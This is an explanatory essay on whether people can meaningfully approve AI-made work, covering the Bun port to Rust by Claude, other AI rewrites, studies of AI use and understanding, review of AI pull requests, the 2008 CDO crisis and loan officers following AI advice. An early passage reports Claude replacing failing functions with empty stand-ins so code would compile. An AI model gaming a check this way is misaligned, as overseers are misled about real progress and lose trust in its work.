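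The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Before merging the port, Sumner waited for every test to pass on all six platforms, confirmed that the tests were really running, and tried some commands by hand. Sumner also read "a lot of the code" beside the original and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies.

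It mattered that Sumner watched the process as well as the result. At one point Claude took the goal of getting the code to compile as permission to replace functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Someone who checked only whether the code compiled would have counted this as progress. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions. The changes included a rule that the reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

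These checks worked quite well. Version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Anthropic moved its own coding tool to the new Bun in June with little disruption. But the port is also known to have broken 19 things that worked before, all since fixed. Most broke because code that looked the same in both languages behaved differently.

One of them illustrates opacity of consequence. In Zig, the program carries out whatever is inside an `assert` check. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks almost identical, but the compiler removes the check and everything inside it from the version that users get. One of these checks contained an instruction that Bun needed to reload a developer's web page after a change. The instruction worked in the debugging version but was missing from the release. A reviewer who compared the two lines could easily have approved them because they looked alike.

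Another regression shows that the tests' value depends on what they cover. Claude had left a placeholder value of 64 where the original program calculated a size, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but real projects reached the lower limit.

Reading a sample wouldn't have reliably found these bugs either. If each of the 19 regressions sat on one line, a random 5 percent sample of the lines would have had a 62 percent chance of including at least one, and would have included only about one on average. The reader would then have had to recognize it. Sampling is better suited to finding problems that occur throughout the code than rare ones.

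The AI reviewers may all miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, both will miss only 4 percent, but if they share a blind spot, the figure could stay at 20 percent. Sumner's reviewers were all Claude, although they had separate conversations, which removed one source of shared error.

GitHub also relied on automated tests, but according to InfoQ, it replaced the old program piece by piece, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. A fault in one piece could therefore show up in daily use before the next pieces arrived. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the code, for about $120,000, and that no human read all 800,000 lines.

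Jovanović also criticizes GitHub for promoting the project as the work of "one engineer and a team of agents". Stephen Toub led the port, but teammates built parts of it and reviewed the work. An investigator who relied on GitHub's description would know whom to ask first but wouldn't know about the reviewers, who may remember what they checked and what they let through.

Ladybird's developers set the strictest test of the three by requiring the old and new programs to produce byte-for-byte identical output. This catches any difference in output, including ones nobody thought to write a test for, but only on the inputs they tried.

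Bun's maintainers still have a large volume of AI-written changes to review. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026), a sceptical piece, counts the open pull requests from Bun's automated account as a proxy for changes written by Claude. There were 1,277 on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, a net increase of about 67 a day. At fifteen minutes each, reviewing just the increase would take nearly 17 hours a day. Some of these requests may be duplicates or experiments. The count is evidence that people can't keep up, or don't try to, but it doesn't show that they are approving changes blindly, because open requests haven't been accepted.

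### Do people understand the AI-made work they accept?

Even when the work is short enough to read, people who let an AI do it may understand little of it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, two small tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

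The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the other group. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs most when approving someone else's code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the task, or kept asking the AI to fix their errors, averaged below 40 percent. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 percent or more. Some of these groups had as few as two people, and participants chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Still, one of the patterns is a problem for anyone relying on records, because a person who has the AI write the code and then questions it until they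 understand can submit the same program as a person who pastes it in unread.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people from universities around Boston write short essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The difference between groups narrowed in later sessions, when people knew the question was coming. People who can't quote one sentence minutes after finishing an essay probably didn't read it closely. Quoting is still a poor measure of understanding, since a lawyer can know exactly what a contract does without being able to recite it.

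Auditors usually arrive months later, and neither experiment tested a delay that long. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, André Barcaui (2025) came closer by randomly assigning 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and giving them a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent.

All three studies are small, and their participants were learning or practising. None tested an experienced professional signing a document in their own field with their job at stake. Such a person already has the background that Shen and Tamkin's programmers lacked and has more reason to read carefully, but is probably also busier. The studies do show that handing in finished work, even code that runs, is weak evidence that the person could explain it.

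### What a polished patch used to show

For years, project maintainers have treated a tidy patch with a clear description and sensible tests as evidence that the contributor had spent hours with the code. This was usually true, because there was hardly any other way to produce such a patch.

Suppose half of all contributors understand their patches. If 90 percent of those who do, and 10 percent of those who don't, can produce a polished patch, then a polished patch comes from someone who understands it 90 percent of the time. Now suppose AI raises those figures to 95 and 80 percent. A polished patch then comes from someone who understands it only 54 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the effect only requires that AI help the people who don't understand more than the people who do.)

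Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that a pull request written largely by AI can arrive with plausible code, a well-written description and its own tests, yet reviewers may still be unable to tell whether any human understood it or will maintain it. They surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience from 31 countries. Respondents didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, reasons specific to the project, evidence beyond automated tests, a contributor who answers questions, and someone who will own the code after the merge.

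When those are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, and Rahman and colleagues call this extra work "reviewability debt". Even a correct change can carry a lot of it. For example, a contributor might send a fix that works without saying why the old code was wrong. The maintainer then spends an afternoon finding out, and ends up being the one who understands a patch that has the contributor's name on it.

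These are self-reports and answers to hypothetical cases, so they show what reviewers say they want, which may differ from what they do. Some behavioural evidence is consistent with these answers. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code than on code written by people. They also cite research finding that many AI-generated pull requests get no review.

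Companies have a similar problem. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, one of whom described generative AI as "a genius junior engineer" that needs constant validation. A manager can ask a human junior a few questions to judge what that person knows, and the judgment will still be useful next month. When an AI system gives a good answer about one change, that is weaker evidence that its answer about the next change will be good.

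Asking the contributor questions may also stop working as a test, because a contributor can paste them into a chatbot and send back fluent replies. A live conversation is harder to fake, but it takes up the time of maintainers who already have too little. Projects are responding with rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 74 percent require human involvement and 51 percent require disclosure, the requirement that failed in the Linux kernel.

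### When is it reasonable to sign without understanding?

People signed things they didn't fully understand long before AI, and most organizations would have to stop work if every signer had to understand everything. Programmers release software without reading the compiled machine code. Surgeons operate based on a pathologist's report, and ministers sign regulations that specialists drafted. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, each of whom had to take much of it on trust.

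This reply is right that a signature can have value even if the signer hasn't read every line. But the older kinds of reliance had supports that AI-made work may lack.

If a surgeon can't explain a diagnosis, an investigator can ask the pathologist who wrote the report and understands it. Bun has something similar, because people wrote the Zig original. Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust, since it is a mechanical translation. That is a good reason to trust the port, but it will weaken as the team rewrites the code in more natural Rust, which it plans to do after version 1.4. A new program written by AI has no human original to consult, and there may be parts of it that nobody has ever understood.

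People trust compilers for different reasons. A compiler does one well-defined job, the same input normally gives the same output, and millions of programmers would notice if it compiled common code incorrectly. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, give the similar example of a laboratory analyser, which staff validate against reference standards and then use without rechecking every result. They point out that this works only if the task is fixed and the validation data represent it. Buyers of mortgage securities before 2008 relied on ratings that had been validated on unrepresentative data. An AI agent doing research does not meet the fixed-task condition, because it gets a different task each time.

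A large task can sometimes be divided into pieces that people can test. One consultant interviewed by Bosch and colleagues described a customer who wanted an underwater vehicle to run at the press of a single button, a request that would have to be broken down into 250 testable parts. Lotz and Wenzel similarly recommend building agents from validated modules, but they warn that the combination remains unvalidated. The loan agreement and the power cut fail in this way, since every clause and every page would pass on its own.

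Testing also becomes impractical when failures must be very rare. Another interviewee, a software architect, works on driver-assistance systems with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a system meets that target, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure (−ln 0.05 divided by 10⁻⁸). A million cars driven for an hour a day would accumulate those hours in 300 days, but the system would already be on the road. In such cases, engineers need other grounds for confidence, such as an analysis of the design that someone understands or, for some properties, a machine-checked proof.

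The signer also has to be able to judge the checks. Lotz and Wenzel argue that only people who can check the work can bear responsibility for it, and that someone who has never designed an analysis can't tell whether an agent is doing one correctly. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes the port's success to an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knew the codebase very well. A manager from another team could have confirmed that all the tests passed, but wouldn't have known whether that was good evidence that the port worked.

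Finally, it matters whether the signer's mistakes can be corrected later. Sumner merged the port before he was confident enough to release it, and first made it available as a test version so that users had time to report faults. The team fixed all 19 known regressions. A person who signs a thirty-year contract or a surgical plan gets no test version, so they need to understand more before they sign.

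The signature could at least record which of these grounds the signer relied on. The meanings that US drug regulations offer as examples (review, approval, responsibility, authorship) don't quite describe what Sumner did. A more accurate entry would be "I set the rules for the translation, read part of it, and confirmed that the old tests pass." An outsider could check most of that. The entry would be less helpful for explaining why a particular line is there, because for most of the 780,000 lines, including the `debug_assert!` line, the best available answer is that the Zig version had one like it.

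## What does the 2008 financial crisis show about approving what nobody has read?

In the years before 2008, banks and investors approved hundreds of billions of dollars in securities that almost none of them had read in full. The documents all existed, and named people or firms had signed at every stage. Then US house prices fell, and many of the securities lost most of their value. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) reports that in October 2008 the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses from the crisis at $1.4 trillion. The largest category, $290 billion, came from securities built from slices of other securities, most of them backed by mortgages.

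### From a mortgage to a CDO of CDOs

A lender gives a family a mortgage and sells it to a bank, which collects several thousand similar mortgages. The bank transfers them to a separate company that exists only to hold them. That company pays for the mortgages by selling mortgage-backed securities to investors, who then receive the borrowers' monthly payments. In 2006, Citigroup arranged one such deal from 4,507 mortgages made by New Century.

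The bank divides each deal into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche get paid first, and investors in the bottom tranche take the first losses. Rating agencies then grade the tranches, from AAA for the safest down to BBB and below.

Hardie and MacKenzie (2014), in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem*, describe a typical deal based on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. From a pool of $1 billion, the bank would create $810 million of AAA securities, $150 million rated AA or A, $30 million rated BBB and $10 million below that. If the pool lost $10 million, the bottom tranche would be gone. If it lost $40 million, or 4 percent, the BBB tranche would be gone too, while the AAA investors wouldn't have lost a cent. (Most deals also used spare interest payments to absorb early losses, so the real thresholds were several percentage points higher.)

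BBB tranches were hard to sell, so banks set up new companies to buy them. Each company pooled BBB tranches from many mortgage deals and sold tranches of its own. This arrangement is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. In Hardie and MacKenzie's typical example, 76 percent of the CDO was rated AAA, even though the whole CDO was made of BBB tranches.

Diversification was the justification for the AAA ratings. As an invented example, suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless, and its AAA investors lose money only if more than 20 of them do. The chance of that is about 1 in 50 million if the tranches fail independently, but 1 in 20 if they all fail together. So the AAA rating depended almost entirely on how strongly the tranches' failures were correlated. A national fall in house prices would hurt nearly every mortgage pool at once.

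CDOs had BBB tranches too, and banks pooled those into a CDO of CDOs, or CDO-squared. They even arranged some CDO-cubed deals.

### Who signed?

| Who | What they approved | What they mostly relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | The mortgage | The borrower's application and a valuation of the house |
| Arranging bank | The pool and the prospectus | The lender's data and checks on a sample of loans |
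| Law firm | The legal structure | The contracts and facts from the bank |
| Rating agency | The grade of each tranche | The bank's data or, for a CDO, earlier ratings |
| CDO manager | The choice of tranches to buy | Ratings |
| Bank's risk committee | Keeping or guaranteeing part of the deal | Ratings and the bank's own models |
| Investor | The purchase | Ratings and the prospectus |

An investigator could therefore find out who had approved almost anything, but most of these people had approved only one narrow part of the deal. The lawyers, for example, gave an opinion on whether the mortgages legally belonged to the new company, and had no reason to ask whether the borrowers would repay. Michael Lamont, former co-head of Deutsche Bank's CDO business, said it wasn't his job to decide whether the rating agencies' models used the right assumptions. His remark appears in *The CDO Machine*,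 a chapter of the report by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

### Haldane's billion pages

In April 2009 Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated that an investor in a CDO-squared would have to read more than a billion pages. *Rethinking the financial network* (Haldane 2009) bases the estimate on these typical figures: 200 pages in the prospectus for a mortgage deal, 150 mortgage deals in a CDO, 300 pages in the CDO's prospectus, 125 CDOs in a CDO-squared, and 300 pages in the CDO-squared's prospectus.

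That total is wrong. Haldane's formula multiplies the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses, as if the investor had to read every mortgage prospectus 300 times. The pages should be added. (The corrected figure below is a recalculation from Haldane's inputs and isn't in the speech.)

| Investment | Calculation | Pages | Reading time at two minutes a page |
|---|---|---|---|
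| Mortgage-backed security | 200 | 200 | About 7 hours |
| CDO | 300 + 150 × 200 | 30,300 | About 6 months |
| CDO-squared, Haldane's total | 300 + 200 × 150 × 300 × 125 | 1,125,000,300 | About 18,750 years |
| CDO-squared, corrected | 300 + 125 × 300 + 125 × 150 × 200 | 3,787,800 | About 63 years |

These are working years of 2,000 hours. The corrected total is about 300 times smaller, but Haldane's conclusion still holds, because no investor would spend 63 years reading before buying a security.

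Even the corrected figure is probably too high, because it assumes that no mortgage deal appears twice. With 5,000 mortgages in each deal, Haldane's typical CDO-squared would contain 93.75 million mortgages, more than existed in the United States, so many deals must have appeared more than once. But if only a tenth of the mortgage prospectuses were distinct, reading everything once would still take almost seven years.

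### Why investors didn't run the numbers

Investors could use software instead of relying on reading. A company called Intex sold programs that encoded the rules for who gets paid and in what order. A user entered assumptions about defaults and interest rates, and the software calculated what each tranche would receive. Hardie and MacKenzie, who draw on 104 interviews with people in these markets, found that this was practical for a mortgage-backed security. A single run took minutes at most, and less once a bank had automated it. A thorough analysis needed about a million runs with different assumptions, which was slow but possible if the bank divided the work among many computers.

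A CDO was much harder to analyze because the software had to work through every mortgage deal inside it. One interviewee would start a single run in the evening and look at the result the next morning. At eight hours a run, a million runs would take a thousand computers about eleven months. Analysts typically ran only one likely scenario and perhaps three bad ones. Another interviewee refused to buy CDOs made from other CDOs because he thought nobody could compute their value.

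The securities also didn't pay enough to cover the work. Hardie and MacKenzie compared three real deals by dividing the yearly margin on a $100 million investment in a AAA tranche by the number of underlying mortgages. The margin per mortgage was $53.25 on the mortgage-backed security, $1.14 on the CDO and 7 cents on the CDO-squared. They call this the "lemon-squeezing problem", because each new layer made the securities more complicated while the underlying mortgages produced the same money.

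Buyers were also in a hurry. Banks often sold every tranche of a new mortgage deal in less than four hours, and one CDO manager's firm did its analysis in an hour or two.

### How the agencies rated a CDO

Most investors therefore relied on the ratings. MacKenzie, who interviewed 77 people in the markets, found that all three main agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) had one group for mortgage-backed securities and another for CDOs. To rate a CDO of mortgage securities, the CDO group took the mortgage group's ratings as given and analysed the CDO in much the same way as one made of company debt. Each group was doing its usual job, and neither was responsible for checking whether a bad year for housing would hit all the mortgage deals together.

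Moody's had little data on how often mortgage securities failed together. Gary Witt, a former manager in its CDO unit, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the agency had asked its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. He said of the resulting correlation figures that Moody's "made them up". Witt later got permission to test a few CDOs by examining the securities underneath, but a contract dispute prevented him from buying the software for this.

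According to Hardie and MacKenzie, the agencies assumed correlations of around 0.3, on a scale where 0 means the securities fail independently and 1 means they fail together. A small experiment at one agency found a correlation of about 0.8, but the result had no effect because the people who ran the experiment weren't responsible for CDOs.

Somebody inside a rating agency had found roughly the right answer before the crash. The agency needed to give that answer to the people signing the ratings, not read millions more pages. Those people were busy, because Moody's rated more than two new CDOs every working day in 2006.

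Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. On a single day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded, or warned that it might downgrade, over 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to the US Senate inquiry's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*.

### What did senior bankers know?

In November 2007 Citigroup disclosed that it had $55 billion at risk in subprime mortgages. A later letter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) breaks this down into $13 billion of subprime exposure, $16 billion of "super senior" tranches (the very top of a CDO) and $27 billion of promises to buy CDO securities back. (The parts are rounded.)

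Thomas Maheras, who had helped run the investment bank that built up these positions, said in *Testimony of Thomas Maheras* (2010) that CDOs were "not a focus of my attention" until 2007. They brought in less than 2 percent of the investment bank's revenue, experienced managers several levels below him ran the business, and nearly everyone thought the super senior tranches were safe. Charles Prince, the chief executive, told the Commission that before September 2007 he hadn't known the investment bank was keeping these tranches.

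Citigroup's risk department had set a limit on the super senior positions, as Barnes (2010), one of its risk officers, testified. Some of Citigroup's CDOs paid for their mortgages with short-term debt that they had to resell every few days or weeks, and the bank had promised to buy the debt if nobody else would. A committee had also reviewed and approved these promises. It considered whether the underlying securities were likely to default, but not what would happen if a general panic drove all the buyers away at once, as happened in 2007.

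An auditor could have learned from that approval who made the decision, what they approved and why. The stated reason was probably genuine, but it left out the risk that mattered.

The bank also struggled to produce the information when it needed it. According to a Federal Reserve official whom Hardie and MacKenzie cite, Citigroup admitted to regulators in late 2007 that it had left AAA CDOs out of a calculation of how much capital it needed. The regulators told it to fix this as soon as possible, but the fix took several months because the bank had to analyse the individual mortgages.

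### Robo-signing

When borrowers stopped paying, lenders in about half of US states had to go to court before they could take the house. They usually filed an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge how much the borrower owes and who owns the loan.

Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure documents for GMAC Mortgage. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, he testified to signing as many as 10,000 a month, or about one a minute. He checked some of the figures against a computer screen, but he didn't usually read the rest or look at the attached documents, and he signed without a notary present. Journalists called this robo-signing. At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage documents for lenders, employees signed other people's names. Its founder, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme involving more than a million documents.

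Many of these borrowers had stopped paying, so many of the affidavits may have been correct, but a judge could not tell which ones. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers (companies that collect payments on loans) agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

This was opacity by volume, which the employer created by giving one person so many short affidavits to sign. It resembles the work of a person who approves AI output all day more closely than the CDO case does. The file recorded Stephan's name, the date and the text, and the only false part was his statement that he knew what he was swearing to.

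### Was complexity really the cause?

Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that investors had plenty of data about individual loans and good models of how those loans would perform, but were wrong about house prices.

Their best evidence is a forecast that analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. In the worst of its five scenarios, called "meltdown", house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years and subprime pools lost about 17 percent of their value. That was a reasonable estimate of what a housing slump would do, but the analysts gave the scenario only a 5 percent probability. Prices then fell about twice as far. An investor who had read every page and shared the analysts' optimism would probably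 have bought the securities anyway.

The people who bet against the market also weaken the case for complexity. Sihan Shu, who worked for the hedge fund Paulson & Co., noticed that a typical mortgage security held loans from California, Florida and New York. Combining many of them produced the same mix of states, and so very little diversification, as Shu explained in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*. Finding this out didn't take 63 years. The same weakness ran through nearly every deal, so a careful look at a few was enough. (Hedge funds also had more time than ordinary buyers, and much more to gain from being right.)

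Other critics blame incentives. Almost everyone involved in making CDOs earned fees that rose with the volume sold, whether or not the securities later failed. The banks also ignored some of what they learned. They paid Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans they were buying. The Commission found that 28 percent of the loans Clayton checked in the 18 months to June 2007 failed to meet the required standards. The banks accepted 39 percent of those anyway, even though somebody had read the file, understood it and reported the problem.

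A third group blames fraud. William Black's column *The Lessons Richard Bowen’s FCIC Testimony Should Have Taught the Nation* (New Economic Perspectives, 2015) argues that testimony from Bowen, a former Citigroup manager, exposed three epidemics of financial fraud. Bowen had warned in 2006 that about 60 percent of the mortgages in one of Citigroup's programmes were defective, meaning they broke its rules or lacked required documents. If a borrower's stated income was invented, an investor could read the whole prospectus and still be misled.

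These explanations are compatible, and the dispute is partly about how much weight each deserves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission said the collapse of the housing bubble set off the crisis, and it listed many weaknesses that made the crisis worse. Four of its ten members dissented. Complexity didn't cause house prices to fall or force banks to accept bad loans.

But Foote, Gerardi and Willen's argument works better for mortgage-backed securities than for CDOs. In Hardie and MacKenzie's typical deal, the 17 percent loss in Lehman's meltdown scenario wouldn't reach the AAA tranche of the mortgage security, because the tranches below it make up 19 percent of the pool. It would probably wipe out the BBB tranche, even allowing for spare interest. If that happened in most pools, a CDO made of BBB tranches would lose nearly everything, including its own AAA tranche. So anyone who accepted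 Lehman's forecast should have given the AAA tranche of such a CDO something like a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, which is far more risk than a AAA rating was supposed to mean.

Analysts already had the figures to see that the CDO ratings were much too high, even under optimistic assumptions about house prices. Few people combined them, because one group studied mortgages and another studied CDOs, and connecting the two was slow and expensive. This part of the failure does seem to be due to opacity.

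CDOs also drove out the investors who used to read the loan records. Before CDOs became common, specialists bought the BBB tranches of mortgage deals, earned relatively high returns, and took the time to examine the electronic records. Investors in the AAA tranches could reasonably rely on them, since the specialists would lose money first. CDO managers then paid higher prices for the same BBB tranches, asked for less time to review the loans, and relied on the ratings. The AAA investors may not have noticed any difference, because somebody was still buying the riskier tranches.

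Opacity did more damage once the losses began. Haldane describes banks hoarding cash instead of lending it because they couldn't tell which of their trading partners were exposed, while regulators were still judging risk one firm at a time.

### What did regulators change?

In April 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring issuers of most asset-backed securities to file their payment rules as a program in the programming language Python. Any investor could then have entered a fall in house prices and an estimate of the defaults it would cause, and seen which tranches would still get paid. Intex already offered something similar, but one bank was paying $1.5 million a year for it.

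The SEC left this requirement out of the final rules, which it adopted in August 2014. The rules instead require issuers to publish standardized data on each loan behind public offerings of several types of security, including those backed by mortgages and car loans. The data can include up to 270 items for a home mortgage. Issuers who use the SEC's faster registration process must also file a preliminary prospectus at least three business days before the first sale, whereas buyers in 2006 often had only a few hours.

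For these faster offerings, the chief executive of the company that puts the loans into the deal must also sign a certification. It states that they have reviewed the prospectus and are familiar with the loans, the structure and the main risks. They must also have a reasonable basis for concluding that the deal is structured to produce the expected payments, although they don't guarantee that it will. This is much more specific than a bare signature, and an investigator could ask the executive what that basis was. But the executive can still rely on other people's work, and the certification doesn't require them to name the assumption that would do the most damage if it were wrong.

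The larger gap is that the rules cover only public offerings. Banks sold most CDOs privately, and the SEC didn't adopt its proposal to extend the data requirements to private sales. Issuers of mortgage securities without government backing have made no registered public offerings after 2013. In September 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to change the loan-level data requirements to bring these issuers back to the public market, partly because the data could reveal borrowers' identities. The rules have therefore rarely applied to the kind of mortgage securities that prompted them, though issuers of securities backed by car loans routinely file the data.

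### How similar is AI-made work?

The person who signs off on a large program made of AI-written parts can make the CDO raters' mistake by relying on separate approvals of the parts. As with Bun's AI reviewers, those approvals are worth less if they all come from one model.

The economics are partly similar too. GitHub's AI bill for its rewrite was about 15 cents a line. Careful reading by an engineer who costs $100 an hour and reads 300 lines in that time would cost 33 cents a line, more than twice as much as the writing. GitHub could decide that the software was worth the extra money, but a CDO investor couldn't do the same, because the security paid a fixed return however much its buyer spent on checking it.

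The comparison is weakest for testing. Bun's developers could run the new code before releasing it and fix the faults that users found later. People could run a CDO as a program too, but the result depended on their assumptions about house prices and borrowers. Only a national housing slump could show whether those assumptions were right, and by then the investors owned the securities and couldn't change them.

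Some of what AI systems produce can't be tested the way code can. A bank might ask one to write a plan for a sudden loss of funding, or a city might ask for a flood plan. People can test these plans with drills and simulations, but only against the disasters they think to include. Whoever signs such a plan should have to state in writing what single event could make most of it fail at once. Answering the same question about a CDO in 2006 would have required a banker to form a view on what would happen if house prices fell everywhere, but not to read 3.8 million pages.

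## Can a person who acts on AI advice give genuine reasons for the decision?

When a form requires a reason, people will nearly always give one. If the reason had nothing to do with the decision, an auditor who relies on it will fix the wrong thing. The argument for human execution therefore depends on people being able to say correctly why they acted.

Philosophers such as Maria Alvarez distinguish the reasons that justify an act from the reasons that moved somebody to do it. A doctor may prescribe an antibiotic because a sales representative praised it, but the prescription is justified because the drug kills the patient's bacteria. A third kind is the reason somebody records. The doctor would probably write "bacterial infection", which is true and justifies the prescription but isn't what moved the doctor to prescribe the drug.

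### One refusal, four loan officers

Suppose a woman who earns $5,000 a month asks her bank for a loan to repair her roof. Her credit file shows debt payments of $2,100 a month, and the new loan would add $400. The bank's guideline is that debt payments shouldn't exceed 45 percent of income, though officers can make exceptions. An AI tool recommends refusing her because the payments would reach 50 percent. Here are four ways an officer might come to refuse the loan. (The bank and the people are fictional.)

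- Ruth reads the file before she opens the tool, works out the 50 percent herself and decides to refuse. Then she sees that the tool agrees.
- Omar reads the recommendation first. He checks the sum, considers whether the applicant's savings make up for her debts, concludes that they don't, and refuses.
- Jill has used the tool for two years and has rarely seen it make a mistake. She accepts the recommendation and copies its explanation into the form.
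- Neil has a long queue and approves the recommendation with one click. The form then asks him for a reason, so he looks through the file until he finds the debts.

All four files contain the entry "Refused. Debt payments would reach 50 percent of monthly income", followed by a name and a time. If the figure is right and the guideline is sensible, that reason justifies all four refusals equally well, but the files don't show whether it was why the officer refused.

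One test is whether the decision would have changed if somebody had shown the stated reason to be false. Suppose the applicant paid off a car loan of $700 a month last week, and her credit file doesn't show it yet. Her monthly payments would then be $1,800, or 36 percent of her income.

| Officer | What led to the refusal | What the officer does on learning the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Her own reading of the file | Approves the loan |
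| Omar | The tool's reason, which he checked | Approves the loan |
| Jill | Trust in the tool | Runs the tool again and follows it |
| Neil | The recommendation and a long queue | Keeps the refusal and looks for another reason |

Omar's reason is still his own even though it came from a machine. People often get reasons from colleagues and textbooks, and those reasons become their own if they assess them. Jill is harder to classify. Her decision may well change once the tool has the new figure, but that could be because the tool's recommendation changed. To find out whether the debts mattered to her, someone would have to correct the figure while the tool kept recommending refusal. She would probably refuse again, which would suggest that she was following the recommendation rather than weighing the debts.

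The test can also reject a genuine reason. If Ruth had also noticed two missed payments and would have refused for those alone, correcting the debt figure wouldn't change her decision, even though the figure had influenced it. Asking about all her reasons together mostly solves this. To have a genuine reason, a person must also understand it, which the test doesn't check. An officer who refuses everybody above 45 percent would pass even without knowing why lenders care about that number.

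In practice, the officer has to guess what they would have decided without the advice. Researchers often avoid this by recording a decision before showing the advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people judged loan applications alone, then saw an AI's prediction and explanation and could change their answers. A bank that did this could at least tell which refusals officers would have made anyway.

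### Is "the tool is usually right" a reason?

If Jill had written "I refused because the tool is usually right", she would have been telling the truth. That reason would also pass the test, since she would stop following the tool if she learned it was wrong half the time. Deference can be a genuine reason, and Jill's record is misleading only because she wrote down a different one.

Whether it is a good reason depends on how she knows that the tool is reliable. David Hume thought people should trust testimony because experience has shown such testimony to be accurate, while Thomas Reid thought they could trust it unless they had grounds for doubt. Jill's two years of experience seem to meet Hume's stricter standard for the tool's approvals, because she has seen how they turned out. But she knows almost nothing about its refusals, since a bank normally doesn't find out whether the people it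 turned away would have repaid.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that people can legitimately treat a technology as an authority if they understand well enough what it does and what it can't do, as they do with a calculator. Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons for believing something, not be added to them. On this view, Jill should stop thinking about the file once she has the recommendation.

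Following a tool's advice only because it is right on average can be dangerous. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They estimated that its recommendations were better overall than what the doctors had done, but the advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. A doctor who knew only that the system was usually right would have had no reason to trust it less for those patients.

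The same team then gave 228 critical care physicians a set of complex cases, for which a panel of experts had already rated every possible treatment. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8 percent. Physicians without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1 percent of the time, a difference from the advised group that could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment, which is more like Omar than Jill. Still, advised physicians picked the exact treatment recommended 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for physicians who hadn't seen the recommendation, and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

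Even where the tool's reliability justifies the refusal, citing it doesn't show the applicant how to contest the decision. If the reason is "debt payments would reach 50 percent", she knows to send proof that she paid off the car. To dispute "the tool is usually right", she would need its error rate, and even an error rate of 10 percent wouldn't show that her refusal was one of the errors.

This is close to a distinction philosophers draw between knowing that something is so and understanding why. In Duncan Pritchard's example, a child's house has burned down and his parent tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child now knows the cause, but may have no idea how wiring could start a fire. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes understanding as a group of abilities, including explaining the matter in your own words and drawing the right conclusion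 when the facts are slightly different. Telling someone a fact doesn't usually give them those abilities.

Ruth relies on other people's word too, because she got the $2,100 figure from a credit agency and didn't check it. But she reasoned from that figure herself, so she can tell the applicant which fact mattered, whereas Jill took the conclusion on trust.

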